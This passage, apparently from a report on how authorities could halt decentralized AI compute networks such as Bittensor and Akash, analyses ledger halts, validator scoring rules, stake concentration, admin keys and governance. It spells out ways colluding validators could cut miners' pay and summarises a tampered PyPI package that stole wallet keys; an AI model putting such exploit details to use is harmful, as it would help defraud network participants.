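On 2 July 2024, a thief began emptying Bittensor wallets using private keys captured by a tampered software package. The Opentensor Foundation, which develops Bittensor, moved to stop the ledger 35 minutes later. The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) gives the foundation's own timeline. *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024), by Manifold, the company behind the Targon subnet, describes what happened on a bridge, a service that converts TAO into a version tradable on Ethereum.

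| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:06 | The theft begins |
| 19:20 | The thief starts sending TAO over the bridge |
| 19:26 | The foundation notices unusual transfers |
| 19:31 | Manifold and the bridge's team close the bridge |
| 19:41 | The foundation puts the ledger validators behind a firewall to keep other nodes from connecting |

The thief took about 32,000 TAO, then worth $8 million. Only 3,000 got across the bridge. The thief kept sending tokens after the bridge closed, and another 10,000 got stuck there. So the few people who ran the bridge had limited the damage before the foundation intervened in the ledger.

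Reports differ on whether the ledger kept producing blocks. Bittensor co-founder Ala Shaabana said it was in "safe mode", according to Protos' *‘Decentralized’ AI network Bittensor halted in response to $8M hack*. This suggests that it kept running but refused transactions. However, CoinGape reported that block explorers, public websites that display a ledger's contents, showed no new blocks for more than six hours.

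The post-mortem explains how both could be true. An explorer gets its data from a node, and the firewall kept nodes from connecting, so explorers would have frozen even if the validators were still making empty blocks for one another. The foundation also can't have used Safe Mode, a software feature that blocks most transactions while the ledger runs, because Bittensor's *Chain Release Notes* show that it reached the main network only on 12 July. So the foundation did stop transactions, but the explorers can't show whether the validators stopped making blocks. Later block numbers could settle this, because a ledger running at full speed would have added 7,200 blocks a day after the large thefts, which Manifold places in blocks 3,307,851 and 3,307,852.

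The halt may also have taken longer to take effect than the post-mortem implies. The Block's *Bittensor halts network after reported security attack on wallets* (2024), published at 02:47 UTC on 3 July, describes the last visible block as about three hours old. A later article from the outlet, published at 11:28 UTC on 4 July, dates the last finalized transaction to about 35 hours earlier. Both times are around midnight, more than four hours after the firewall went up. The reporters may have checked the explorer well before publication, but the agreement between the two articles suggests that some blocks still got through that evening.

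On 5 July the Opentensor Foundation was still working to restore normal operation, according to ChainCatcher (2024). The foundation later announced that the main network would open fully in less than an hour, with every type of transaction available. Its notice gives the same day for the release of version 7.3.0 of its software. Bittensor dates that release to 12 July, so full service returned ten days after the halt. Some types of transaction probably worked sooner, because the foundation had promised a gradual reopening.

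People could still trade TAO already on exchanges, at about $228 on 4 July, but they couldn't send more there from their own wallets.

In practice, Bittensor's Nakamoto coefficient was one. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Bittensor wallets drained* points out that the group halted the ledger unilaterally, although its website promised a network in which "no single entity is a sole authority". Protos compares the halt to one in October 2022, when the validators of BNB Chain, a much larger blockchain, paused it after a $600 million hack and kept the hacker from moving $430 million of the money. In both cases people chose to stop a ledger to protect its users, and a court could order the same people to do it again.

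It is less clear who could stop Bittensor's ledger today. Its documentation doesn't name the approved validators, and someone with administrative powers can change the list. If one organization still runs most of the validators, it could presumably stop the ledger as quickly as the foundation did. Whoever holds the administrative powers could also help Bittensor recover by replacing validators that a government had shut down.

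No published account seems to record whether miners kept answering requests during the halt. They probably could have, because scoring validators send requests to miners directly and can use a saved copy of the directory to find them. However, Manifold reports that the thief had drained large validators, and some validator owners may have taken machines offline to protect their remaining keys. The halt shows how fast one organization could stop the ledger, but it is not evidence that inference can continue while the ledger is stopped.

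### What keeps running when the ledger stops

The evidence from Akash is better because its ledger stops on purpose during major upgrades. All validators halt at a block number set in advance, install new software and start again. The plan in Polkachu's *Prop 308* for an October 2025 upgrade allowed for 60 to 90 minutes without ledger activity.

Akash Network's *Akash Mainnet8 Upgrade* tells providers what to expect during that upgrade. Providers first switch off the program that connects their machines to the marketplace. The guide says customers' containers "continue to run as usual", so a model in a container would keep responding to requests. But customers can't start, change or end a deployment, open a command line inside a container or read its logs. The guide is a set of instructions from the network's developers, not a measurement, but providers who followed it would quickly have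 noticed if their customers' programs had stopped.

A halt of several days is a harder test, and Akash doesn't seem to have had one. It would affect the two networks in different ways:

| | Akash | Bittensor |
|---|---|---|
| Machines already at work | Keep answering requests | Can keep answering requests from scoring validators with a saved directory |
| New customers | Can't get a lease, but can use an API that already has machines | Can use an API that already has miners |
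| New machines | Can't register or bid | Can't register |
| Operators' pay | Providers can't collect | Miners get no new tokens if blocks stop |

On Akash, stopping the ledger freezes leases instead of ending them. This is less disruptive than closing the website in the earlier invented case, where leases ran out and most customers couldn't renew. A stopped ledger can't record that a deposit has run out or that a lease has closed, so a customer who still needs a machine may be able to keep using it. Machines fall idle when their customers finish, because nobody else can lease them. With four-day leases, up to half the machines might be idle after two days, or fewer if many customers carried on.

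Akash has traditionally charged for leases by the block. If the ledger made no blocks for three days, a provider renting out a GPU for $2 an hour would do $144 of work that the escrow account never paid for. If the software charged by the clock instead, the provider would eventually get the money, but many customers' deposits could run out by the time the ledger restarted, and their leases would all close at once. Either way, the provider gets nothing during the halt and has to decide whether to keep paying for electricity or unplug the machine, which it can do at any time, whatever the ledger shows.

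The restart could also cause problems. Akash Network's *Mainnet 18*, the guide to a June 2026 upgrade, describes two features that now use clock time instead of block count, including the check for outdated price data. After a long halt, all the stored prices would be too old, so customers couldn't buy credits and providers couldn't convert their credits to AKT until new prices arrived.

The other is a notice period for providers who want a machine back. A customer and a provider can agree on a period of one hour to 30 days, during which the provider can't close the lease. If a provider gave three days' notice just before the ledger halted for three days, the provider could close the lease as soon as the ledger restarted, and the customer would have had no chance to lease another machine.

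On Bittensor, the missing emissions would matter most. Each day without blocks would cost miners across the network about $370,000 in total. The schedule for creating tokens advances with the blocks, so those tokens would be issued later, but miners would get no extra pay for working during the halt. A miner renting a GPU at $2 an hour would lose $48 a day. Many would probably wait a day or two, especially if the developers promised a quick restart, but far fewer would wait a month.

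The directory would also get less accurate. A miner that moved to a new internet address couldn't publish it, and scoring validators would keep trying the old one. Subnet owners could get around this by sharing a list of addresses outside the ledger. On Akash, a customer and a provider who already knew each other could agree on a price and pay by bank transfer, but without the escrow account that protects them both, they would need some reason to trust each other.

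Stopping the ledger is therefore a poor emergency measure, because models that are already running would keep running. It would do more damage if police also raided the machines, because no new machines could register to replace the ones seized. If a raid took 900 of 1,000 machines, the network would have at most 100 until the ledger restarted.

### Akash's move to Solana

Akash plans to give up its own validators. In its December 2025 request for proposals, Akash Network said that running a separate ledger ties up a lot of AKT in staking and takes developers' time away from the marketplace. It wanted to buy security from a larger ledger and pay according to use. The Block reported that Akash's founder, Greg Osuri, had already called Solana a "strong contender".

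On 2 November 2026, Akash announced that it would move to Solana over 24 months. Basis Desk's *Akash Network Approves 24-Month Migration to Solana* (2026), which summarizes the press release, lists the marketplace, AkashML and Homenode, a set of tools for people who contribute computing power, as part of the move. But the vote behind the announcement covered only the token. The marketplace still needs its own vote, the test with providers and then a 14-day rehearsal, so it could stay on its current chain for longer than 24 months.

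If the move goes ahead, a government that wanted to stop Akash's ledger would have to deal with Solana's validators, which switched to a new voting system, Alpenglow, on 21 October. Faridi (2026) reports in *Solana’s Alpenglow Upgrade Activates October 21, Targeting 150ms Finality* that the system is meant to cut the time to finality from about 12.8 seconds to 0.15. A block becomes final after one round of voting if validators with 80% of the stake vote for it, according to AiSeek's *Alpenglow cuts Solana finality from 12.8 seconds to about 150 milliseconds* (2026). If fewer respond, 60% is enough after a second round. Stopping Solana would therefore require stopping validators with more than 40% of its stake, compared with a third on Akash's own ledger.

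The larger obstacle is that halting a shared ledger would also stop unrelated projects. Halting Akash's present ledger would mostly affect people who use Akash or own AKT. Halting Solana would freeze io.net's token payments along with every other project there, most of which have nothing to do with AI. A court might therefore approve halting Akash's ledger but refuse to halt Solana.

A narrower order could tell validators to keep Solana running but leave out Akash's transactions. Complying would cost them almost nothing, because Akash expects its whole marketplace to pay 0.075 SOL a day in fees, according to Daodu, or about $7 at early November prices. But validators take turns proposing blocks, so if half of them obeyed, Akash's transactions would wait until one of the others had a turn. To keep them out entirely, validators with more than 40% of the stake would have to refuse to vote for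 any block that contained them. Ethereum's validators never went that far with Tornado Cash, even while US sanctions were in force.

Akash currently asks its validators to watch a Discord channel during upgrades and to use it to "reach emergency consensus" if something goes wrong. That makes repairs easier, but it also gives a government a short list of people to approach. *Solana Validators Adopt Anza’s Alpenglow Upgrade Targeting 150-Millisecond Finality* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes Solana's validators as independent operators who run software from a company called Anza and pay a recurring admission fee. Akash's developers couldn't call them and ask for a pause. After Akash moves to Solana, the easier target might be whoever can change Akash's own program there, because that person could stop the marketplace without affecting the rest of Solana.

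Akash's old ledger could be at its weakest during the move. The portal to Solana works in only one direction, so AKT that moves there can't come back to support the old validators. If three-quarters of the staked AKT left, about 22 million would remain, and a newcomer could get a third of the voting power by staking 11 million, which would cost less than $7 million at $0.61 each. Orders, bids and leases would still depend on that ledger if the marketplace had not yet moved. Akash could reduce the risk by moving the marketplace early or paying people to keep their tokens staked.

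### Elections on Bittensor

Bittensor plans to stay on its own ledger but change who runs it. Under the proposed system, Nominated Proof of Stake, anyone who holds TAO could nominate validator candidates by staking tokens behind them, and the software would choose the active validators according to that support.

Elections would help only if the winners were independent of one another. If a few large TAO holders backed most of the winning candidates, or the foundation's own candidates won most of the seats, a government would still need to compel only a few people. If many independent organizations ran the validators, no single one could put them all behind a firewall. That would make another halt like the one in July 2024 much harder, but it would also make it harder to stop a thief in time.

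Elections would also let a hostile buyer acquire votes in Bittensor, which its approved list of validators now prevents. With TAO at $250, each million TAO staked behind the validators would add about $125 million to the price of a third of the votes, so even modest participation would make Bittensor's ledger far more expensive to stop this way than Akash's.

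## Validators that score the miners

Validators that score miners can cut off pay on a single Bittensor subnet while the ledger runs normally, whereas a stopped ledger cuts off pay on every subnet. Akash and io.net have no equivalent role, so this lever exists only on Bittensor. The argument for this lever is that a few validators hold most of the stake, stake determines the scores, scores determine miners' pay, and miners who earn nothing will leave.

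### How scores become pay

Bittensor's formula for combining the scores, Yuma Consensus, is meant to stop validators from colluding to overpay their own miners. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* and Learn Bittensor's *Implementation of the Yuma Consensus Epoch* describe what the ledger's software does on each subnet at the end of a cycle:

1. It rescales each validator's scores so that they add up to 1. It ignores validators with a weight below 1,000, and only the subnet's owner may score itself.
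2. For each miner, it finds the highest score that validators with at least half of the active stake support. This stake-weighted median is the consensus score.
3. It cuts any score above the consensus down to it, which Bittensor calls clipping.
4. It multiplies each clipped score by the validator's share of the stake and adds up the results for each miner.
5. It divides the miners' pay in proportion to those totals.

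If *S* is a validator's share of the stake, *W* its score for a miner and *C* the consensus score for that miner, then

miner's total = sum over validators of S × min(W, C).

Suppose validators A, B and C hold 40%, 35% and 25% of a subnet's stake, and the subnet has two miners, X and Y. Normally all three validators score X at 0.8 and Y at 0.2. Then a court orders A to score X at 0. A's scores must add up to 1, so A scores Y at 1. Later, B receives the same order.

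| | No order | A obeys | A and B obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake supporting 0.8 for X | 100% | 60% | 25% |
| Consensus score for X | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| X's stake-weighted total | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0 |
| X's share of miners' pay | 80% | 71% | 0% |
| A's share of validators' pay | 40% | 12% | 50% |
| C's share of validators' pay | 25% | 37% | 6% |

When only A obeys, B and C still have 60% of the stake, so the consensus stays at 0.8 and X's total falls to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. X's pay falls by much less, because the software clips A's inflated score for Y back to 0.2. If B obeys too, C's 25% is too little to support any score for X, so the software clips C's 0.8 to zero and X earns nothing.

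A validator's pay depends on how well the miners it backed are doing. The software uses a running average of each validator's past backing. This average moves a tenth of the way toward the latest scores every cycle, so most of the change in the table would take about a day. A validator that obeyed alone would lose 70% of its income. But if a majority obeyed, C would lose income instead, because the formula penalizes disagreement with the majority regardless of the majority's reasons.

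Bittensor acknowledges that its guarantees assume an honest majority of stake. Even an honest majority can lose some of its share to a minority that favors its own miners. In Bittensor's simulations of 512 participants, honest validators with 60% of the stake kept that share only if honest miners deserved at least 60% of the scores. When scores varied widely between validators, that requirement rose to 73%, because favoritism was harder to tell from ordinary disagreement.

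### Cutting off every miner

A majority can withhold the miners' pay by giving the full score to the subnet owner's key, which makes the software hold the pay back. Bittensor users call this burning. The majority can't give every miner a zero because each validator's scores have to add up to 1.

Subnets used to lose little by burning their miners' pay. Since mid-2026, burning has reduced a subnet's share of new TAO, according to TAO Daily's *TaoFlow Is Gone as Bittensor Ships Its Biggest Emission Mechanism Overhaul Yet*. A subnet that burns all its miners' pay would normally get no new TAO. Its validators would still receive alpha, but alpha's price would probably fall. The penalty ends one cycle after the burning stops, so a government could apply this pressure for a few hours and then lift it.

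The published rules seem to leave validators another way to cut off existing miners' pay. Suppose A gave its whole score to one newly registered miner, B gave its whole score to another, and C scored neither. No miner would have the support of half the stake, so every consensus score would be zero and the validators would collect the miners' share. If C gave one of the two newcomers even a small score, that miner would collect all the miners' pay, and the rest would still earn nothing. The penalty for burning wouldn't apply, because nobody had scored the owner's key.

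Ordering validators to go silent would be less effective. By default, a silent validator's last scores count for another 5,000 blocks, or about 17 hours. After that, the software counts only the other validators' stake. If A went silent, B would have 58% of that stake and could set the consensus alone. A raid on the largest validator might therefore give the next largest control of the subnet.

A majority could also use its scores more narrowly. On Chutes, miners earn more for supplying more inference capacity, provided they prove that they use protected hardware. Validators could add a condition that miners not run a particular banned model, which would give miners a reason to drop that model and keep serving the others. The validators would have to detect the model, which would be difficult if miners ran it for private customers.

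### How few validators make a majority

The most detailed study of Bittensor's stake is by Lui and Sun. They collected 6,664,830 daily records covering 121,567 wallets on all 64 subnets that existed between March 2023 and 12 February 2025. For each subnet, they measured how much stake the richest 1% of wallets held and how many wallets it would take to reach 51% of the stake.

The top 1% of wallets held a median of 90% of a subnet's stake. In more than half of the subnets, less than 1% of wallets could form a majority. Larger and older subnets were generally less concentrated.

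These percentages make power look more concentrated than it was, because they count miners' wallets, and miners don't need stake. If 10,000 wallets had used a subnet over time and it had 64 equally powerful validators, a majority would be 33 validators, or only 0.33% of the wallets.

Lui and Sun's separate figures for validators are more useful. They include the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the validators' shares. The median across subnets was 0.06, equivalent to about 17 equal validators, nine of which would make a majority. The most concentrated subnet had an index of 0.47, equivalent to about two equal validators.

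Since one person can run several validators, a government might need to compel fewer people than the figures suggest. Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, another decentralized AI company, so they have a commercial interest in how Bittensor compares, but they used public ledger data that others can check.

One proposal is to cap each wallet's counted stake at the 88th percentile. In tests, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. Large holders could evade the cap by splitting their stake among many wallets.

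Their data stop the day before Bittensor introduced alpha tokens, which changed how stake works. Nobody seems to have repeated the full study since, but there are some newer figures:

- *The root network.* In July 2026 it held 5,437,066 TAO, or 73% of all staked TAO, according to Bittensor's *Root Reborn* (2026), which says that stake there "gravitates to size".
- *Exchanges.* Gaspar (2026), in *State of Bittensor*, reports that the crypto exchange Kraken was the second-largest validator on the root network in April. Gaspar, a strategist at the trading firm FalconX, also owns a company that sells Bittensor data.
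- *Alpha holders.* Gaspar found that on many subnets, the top 20 to 50 holders owned most of the alpha in circulation.
- *The largest validators overall.* TAO Outsider, an unsigned blog, puts the top ten at about 34% of total stake, but doesn't explain its method.

At 0.18 per TAO, the whole root network has a weight of about 980,000. People had staked at most 3.5 million alpha on Targon in August, so root validators could supply at least 22% of the weight if they all scored there. Their share would be larger on a new subnet. A subnet creates up to 7,200 alpha a day for its participants, so that alpha would take roughly four and a half months to outweigh the root network.

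Root stake counts on every subnet where its validator is active, so one order to a large root validator could affect many subnets. The same operators also appear to be active on almost every subnet. FlowSniper Research's *The Subnet Hierarchy*, another unsigned source, ranks one validator best on 52% of subnets, and two together hold the top rank on about three-quarters. It ranks validators by performance, which may not match their voting weight.

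### Would miners stop at once?

Miners would notice the missing pay within 72 minutes, when the cycle ended. Someone renting a GPU at $2 an hour would lose $2.40 per cycle and might wait a few hours in case it was a mistake. Unlike a fall in the token's price, a score of zero leaves even miners with the cheapest power no income. Most would probably leave within days, some for other Bittensor subnets where the same validators had no majority.

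Many subnets have already cut their miners' pay voluntarily. On 16 April 2026, 67 of the 128 subnets were burning at least 99% of it, and 20 were burning none, according to Gaspar. Under the rules at the time, burning could help a subnet by reducing how many tokens miners sold. The subnets continued to exist, but that doesn't show that unpaid miners kept working. Some may have had outside income, and others may have had no real work to do.

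Miners elsewhere were still earning a total of 2,192 TAO a day in July, according to Bittensor. This is more than 41% of the 3,600 TAO issued daily because miners receive alpha, whose total value can exceed that of the new TAO.

A government that wanted to stop inference within minutes could order validators to stop forwarding customers' requests. In Bittensor's standard layout, this would work without changing anyone's pay, but the government would have to compel every validator that carries traffic. On a subnet with a central gateway, such as Chutes, it would have to order the gateway's operator to stop instead.

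### Would stakers move their tokens?

People who disliked what A and B were doing could move their stake to C, and the software would count it toward C at the end of the next cycle. C would need to grow from 25% to 50% before X could earn anything again, so a third of the stake behind A and B would have to move.

Stakers have mixed incentives. Validators A and B would pay them more than C would, because the formula rewards the majority. But investors who held the subnet's alpha would lose money if the subnet stopped doing anything useful and alpha's price collapsed, so they have a strong reason to act quickly.

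Root stakers have much less reason to act. Gaspar found that 59% of the 10,000 largest TAO holders staked on the root network, typically with about 95% of their TAO. The failure of one subnet would barely affect them, and many may not follow how their validator scores miners. Those who stake through Kraken would probably have to withdraw their TAO before choosing another validator. TAO Daily's *The Joint Analysis That Could Reshape Conviction Before Its Next Layer Ships* estimates that exchanges and custodians hold about a quarter of all TAO.

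### Could customers pay miners directly?

Miners could sell inference to anyone, but most customers couldn't easily buy it from them directly. A miner would have to change its software to accept outside requests and bill for them, and customers would have to check the quality of the answers themselves.

The company behind a front end could more easily pay the miners out of its sales. Chutes and Lium, a subnet that rents out GPUs, were spending all or most of their revenue buying back their own alpha, according to Gaspar. They could spend it on miners instead. This would keep part of the service running, but a court could easily act against the company making the payments.

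A planned upgrade could make direct payment more practical. Bittensor's *Network upgrades, in order* describes credits with a fixed dollar value that people would create by burning alpha, and published addresses for services that accept those credits.

### What the subnet's owner can do

The owner decides what miners must do and how validators should test them. Validators who run the owner's testing software might adopt a change simply by installing an update. A court could therefore go to the owner first and turn to the validators only if they refused the update.

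The owner can change many of the subnet's settings with immediate effect, but not the rule that half the stake decides a miner's score. According to Bittensor's *Hyperparameters*, only the network's administrators can change that setting, and according to Learn Bittensor, the same is true of the maximum number of validators. The owner can change the division of emissions once a week, but a larger share for miners wouldn't help those with a score of zero.

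Bittensor plans an optional system called Null Consensus, in which the validator with the most stake would alone set miners' pay. A subnet that adopted it would be far easier to shut down, because a government would need to compel only one validator.

An owner who lost control of the scoring could start again on a new subnet. When all 128 places are full, a new subnet replaces the one with the lowest average price among those at least four months old. Miners could follow the owner, but Gaspar points out that they may be anonymous and so hard to bring along. The new subnet would also receive little new TAO at first, because Bittensor is designed so that a new subnet's average price rises slowly.

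Owners can lose their subnets too. Since July 2026, people have been able to take over a subnet more than a year old by locking up its alpha. *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) explains that locked alpha earns "conviction" over time, reaching 63% of its full value after about 43 days. A challenger needs more conviction than anyone else and, since August, at least enough to equal 18% of the eligible alpha, according to Taostats. Someone who locked up 30% would reach that threshold in about 39 days, and someone who locked up 20% would take about 99. The owner's own locked alpha counts in full immediately, which makes a well-prepared owner hard to remove.

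A government with enough money could use this rule to take over a subnet, though not in an emergency. Investors could use it to replace an owner who had obeyed a court order. In either case, the ousted team could rebuild elsewhere.

### New miners and new validators

New miners don't help against hostile scoring, because the same validators score them. If the majority is burning all the miners' pay, a subnet can admit 60 newcomers a day, and each will pay the registration fee and earn nothing. The miners' total pay, *E* in the earlier formula for the number of GPUs a subnet can support, is then zero. Newcomers would help only if someone else paid them.

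New scoring validators could help, since anyone can register and compete for stake. The minimum weight of 1,000 costs about $14,000 in Targon's alpha, at August's pool price and $250 per TAO, but it is only about 0.02% of the subnet's possible weight. A newcomer who wanted half the weight might need as many as 4.5 million alpha, and the pool held only 2.4 million. They would have to persuade existing holders to sell or to stake with the new validator, an obstacle that also protects Targon from a hostile buyer.

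Bittensor has made it easier to become a validator on the root network. Since July 2026, newcomers have paid a fee that starts at 1 TAO and rises with demand, and they no longer need more stake than the smallest member. But when the root network is full, each newcomer replaces the member with the least stake, so a validator who joins without attracting backers may soon be replaced too.

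## Core developers and holders of administrative keys

Bittensor's scoring formula, its registration fee and its list of ledger validators are all part of its software, so anyone who could change that software could change all three. People often say that "the developers" control a network, but that control consists of three powers, which may belong to different people:

- Writing the code means deciding what goes into the official version.
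- Distributing it means running the sites and update channels from which people download it.
- Putting it into force means making the network follow the new rules.

| | Writing | Distributing | Putting into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bittensor | Latent 11, since April 2026 | Public code and package sites | Three Opentensor Foundation keys |
| Akash | Mainly Overclock Labs | Public code sites | A vote of AKT stakers, then installation by validators |
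| io.net | The company | The company | The company |

On io.net, one order to the company would cover all three powers, and because the code is closed, nobody else could keep the network running with a copy of it.

Bittensor divides the powers, at least formally. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026) reports that a team called Latent 11 took over the codebase in April. The Opentensor Foundation had been stepping back since February, when co-founder Jacob Steeves became an ordinary participant and the post of chief executive disappeared. BlockEden.xyz says governance has moved to validators, subnet owners and stake-weighted decisions, but Bittensor's own documentation contradicts that.

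### Three keys on Bittensor

According to Bittensor's *Governance*, all changes to the protocol go through "sudo", a set of unlimited administrative powers. The Triumvirate holds sudo through a shared wallet with three keys, all belonging to the Opentensor Foundation. Bittensor has no on-ledger vote. It once had a senate of leading root validators, but the software no longer includes it.

The program that works out balances, scores and pay is called the runtime, and the ledger itself holds the copy that counts. A runtime upgrade replaces it:

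1. Developers turn the new code into a single file.
2. One key holder proposes a transaction that would swap the stored program for the new file, and enough of the others sign it.
3. The ledger validators put the transaction into a block, as they would any other.
4. From the next block onward, every computer that keeps the ledger runs the new program.

Validators don't have to install anything when the stored program changes. A validator who objected would have to override the program and so leave the ledger that everyone else follows. Only changes to the surrounding software, such as how the computers find each other, need each operator's cooperation.

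The holders of the administrative keys could do much more precise damage than halting the whole ledger. The Triumvirate could cut off a single subnet's emissions within one pay cycle. It could also abolish permissionless entry for miners, which is a rule in the runtime, and require newcomers to get approval before registering. Even then, existing miners could keep answering requests.

Forcing the key holders to act might be legally difficult if the change needed new code. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's phone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in, so no higher court decided whether such an order was lawful. An order to change an existing setting would give the key holders less to contest, and they can use sudo to make that change without an upgrade.

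Arresting the key holders would achieve much less than compelling them. If too few were left to sign, nobody could change the rules, but the ledger would keep running under the existing ones. The network would be in danger later, when something needed fixing. Bittensor's *Releases* lists at least a dozen network upgrades from July to October 2026. One in August repaired old accounting errors and changed the rule for taking over a subnet, and the next upgrade raised the cost of a takeover again.

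### The Covenant AI dispute

In April 2026 Covenant AI, one of Bittensor's best-known teams, accused Steeves of controlling the three keys by himself. The team ran three subnets and had trained Covenant-72B, a language model, with more than 70 independent contributors. Unchained, a crypto news outlet, credits that model with a 90% rise in TAO's price in March.

On 9 April, Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports Dare's claim that Steeves "maintains effective control over the triumvirate" and deploys changes whenever he likes. Steeves responded the next day (The Block, *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*, 2026).

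| Dare's charge | Steeves's answer |
|---|---|
| He suspended emissions to Covenant's subnets | He has no ability to do so. He sold some of their alpha, which affected emissions as anyone's sale would |
| He removed the team's power to moderate its own channels | He briefly stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism, then restored the ability |
| He deprecated the team's infrastructure | He didn't know what this meant |
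| He timed large, visible token sales to put pressure on the team | The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams |

Steeves did not respond to the charge that he controls the Triumvirate.

Steeves's denial about emissions may be literally true, because one person can't use a shared wallet that needs several signatures. The Triumvirate as a group, however, could cut a subnet's emissions. A suspension through sudo would leave a public record on the ledger, and neither of The Block's reports mentions such a record. Steeves said he sold because the subnets weren't running and were burning nearly all their miners' pay. But Gaspar found a week later that more than half of all subnets were burning at least 99% of it, so heavy burning didn't set these subnets apart.

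The evidence about the keys is more troubling. A site called Tao Papers, which appeared on the day of Dare's announcement, published material from several whistleblowers. Unchained reports the site's claim that 38 of Bittensor's 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026 came from infrastructure that Steeves controlled, and that the other two key holders signed within minutes. The site's timing suggests a coordinated campaign, but anyone can check the signing times on the ledger. The other two may have signed quickly because they approved whatever Steeves sent them, or because the three had already discussed the upgrades in private.

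TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement and stood at about $262 the next morning. Two weeks later it was around $242, 28% below its price before the announcement. Some of that fall may have been a reversal of the March rally. The miner in the earlier example, who breaks even at $200, would still have been making money.

Steeves predicted that Covenant's subnets would be the first to run "headless", without an owner, and promised a new system of ownership based on locked tokens, which became the conviction rule for subnet takeovers. Introducing it also required the three keys. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* ("Const" is Steeves's online name) explains that an upgrade would let people start building up conviction, but that enabling takeovers would require a further sudo transaction. The upgrade that introduced the locks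 also tightened the code behind TAO's 21 million cap, according to TAO Daily's *Conviction Finally Started Shipping*, so an upgrade can change even the cap.

No public account seems to record whether anyone got Covenant's three subnets working again. Dare said the team would continue its training work outside Bittensor.

### The planned replacement for sudo

Bittensor doesn't dispute that its present system is centralized. Bittensor uses that word in its own roadmap, and says the arrangement was useful for getting the network started. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) sets out what would replace it:

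1. One of up to 20 approved proposers submits a change.
2. The Triumvirate has seven days to vote. Two of the three members must approve, or the proposal dies.
3. Up to 32 reviewers then have at least 24 hours to respond. Sixteen seats go to the largest eligible stakeholders on the root network and 16 to the owners of leading subnets, and anyone who qualifies for both counts once.
4. If 75% of the reviewers approve, the change takes effect in the next block. If 51% object, it fails. Otherwise it takes effect when the delay ends, which can stretch to two days as objections come in.

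A government that wanted to cut off a subnet would need one proposer and two members of the Triumvirate to cooperate. With all 32 reviewers in place, the change would then go through unless at least 17 objected. That many people in different countries might well object within a day to something so drastic, but they would be less likely to notice a small change to a technical setting.

The plan also gives the Triumvirate a strong veto. Replacing a member is a privileged operation, so it would have to go through the same two stages. Two members who were in jail, or under a court order to vote no, could block every later change, including their own removal.

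A hostile buyer would need time to win seats among the reviewers. Stakeholders become eligible only after about 30 days of measurements, subnets must be at least 180 days old, and seats change hands every 60 days.

Bittensor doesn't appear to have deployed any of this. According to its plan, last updated on 3 August 2026, the main network still uses sudo. The new system isn't in the upgrades listed through October or in the next one planned. A June preview of Bittensor's documentation, *Governance* (2026), described the system as live from 24 June, but the later pages contradict it. Steeves had promised the system for the summer, while TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor’s Novelty Search* gives the promise as some time before the end of 2026.

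TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input* describes an earlier draft with a review period of only one hour and a final phase in which a vote would disable sudo. The draft lists emergency upgrades as an unsolved problem. A fast route would let developers repair a dangerous bug, but a government seeking a quick change would want to use the same route. The draft also raises the idea of secret ballots, so that institutional validators could vote without risking legal liability. Secret ballots would make it harder for a court to check whether a reviewer had obeyed an order.

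### How Akash changes its rules

Akash puts its upgrades to a vote of people who stake AKT. Its ledger is built with a toolkit called the Cosmos SDK. By default, a proposal passes if at least about a third of the stake takes part, more than half of the votes are in favor and less than a third are vetoes. Each network can set its own figures. Validators vote on behalf of people who stake with them but don't vote themselves. If an upgrade is approved, validators still have to install the new version during a planned halt of the network.

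An unwelcome change on Akash could fail in the vote or at installation. If validators with a third of the voting power refused to install it, the new version couldn't produce blocks. The ledger would stay stopped until enough validators agreed to install the new version or return to the old one.

If turnout matched that of the Solana vote, a majority would take about 31 million AKT. A few large validators might supply much of that, because validators also vote the tokens of their stakers who don't vote themselves. A court could try to compel these validators to vote a certain way, but stakers would have several days' warning and could override their validator's vote with their own.

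Overclock Labs, whose engineers maintain Akash, asked the community fund for $292,581 for 1,361 hours of engineering done in the second quarter of 2026. The request included a 44.7% buffer in case AKT fell before the team could sell it. A full-time engineer works about 520 hours in a quarter, so the hours billed were equivalent to fewer than three full-time engineers, though the request covers only five projects and probably leaves out other work. The engineers had already done the work, so they would have gone unpaid for it if stakers had voted no. The people who maintain Akash therefore depend to some extent on both the stakers' votes and the token's price.

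### What a poisoned download can do

The Triumvirate and Akash's voters decide the rules of their networks' ledgers, but miners and providers also run programs from download sites on their own machines. The theft that led to Bittensor's July 2024 halt shows how much someone can do through such programs.

Someone uploaded a tampered copy of Bittensor's Python package, version 6.12.2, disguised as the genuine release, to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. When users unlocked their keys, the package sent the keys to the attacker's server, according to the Opentensor Foundation's post-mortem, as reported by The Block. This put at risk anyone who downloaded the package between 22 and 29 May and then staked, delegated or transferred tokens. The large thefts began on 2 July, almost five weeks after the last of those downloads.

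The attacker needed no vote and no administrative key. But the package affected only people who installed it that week and used certain functions, and the foundation thought users of third-party applications were probably safe. A bad update does the most harm where machines install new versions automatically.

German police used this route in January 2021 against Emotet, a network of hijacked computers. They took over its update channel and sent the machines a module that removed the malware that April. The owners of those machines were victims who wanted the malware gone, but a miner who discovered that an update had disabled a model could reinstall the old version. Open-source code also makes such changes easier to spot.

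A government could also order PyPI or GitHub to take the software down. Machines that already had it would keep working, but newcomers would have to find it elsewhere. GitHub's removal of the Tornado Cash code lasted only weeks, and copies of popular open-source software are easy to find. The programs that run the language models mostly come from separate projects with many other users, so a takedown of Bittensor's or Akash's code wouldn't affect them.

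### Prosecuting the developers

The best evidence of how arrests affect a network comes from two crypto mixers whose developers have gone to trial or prison.

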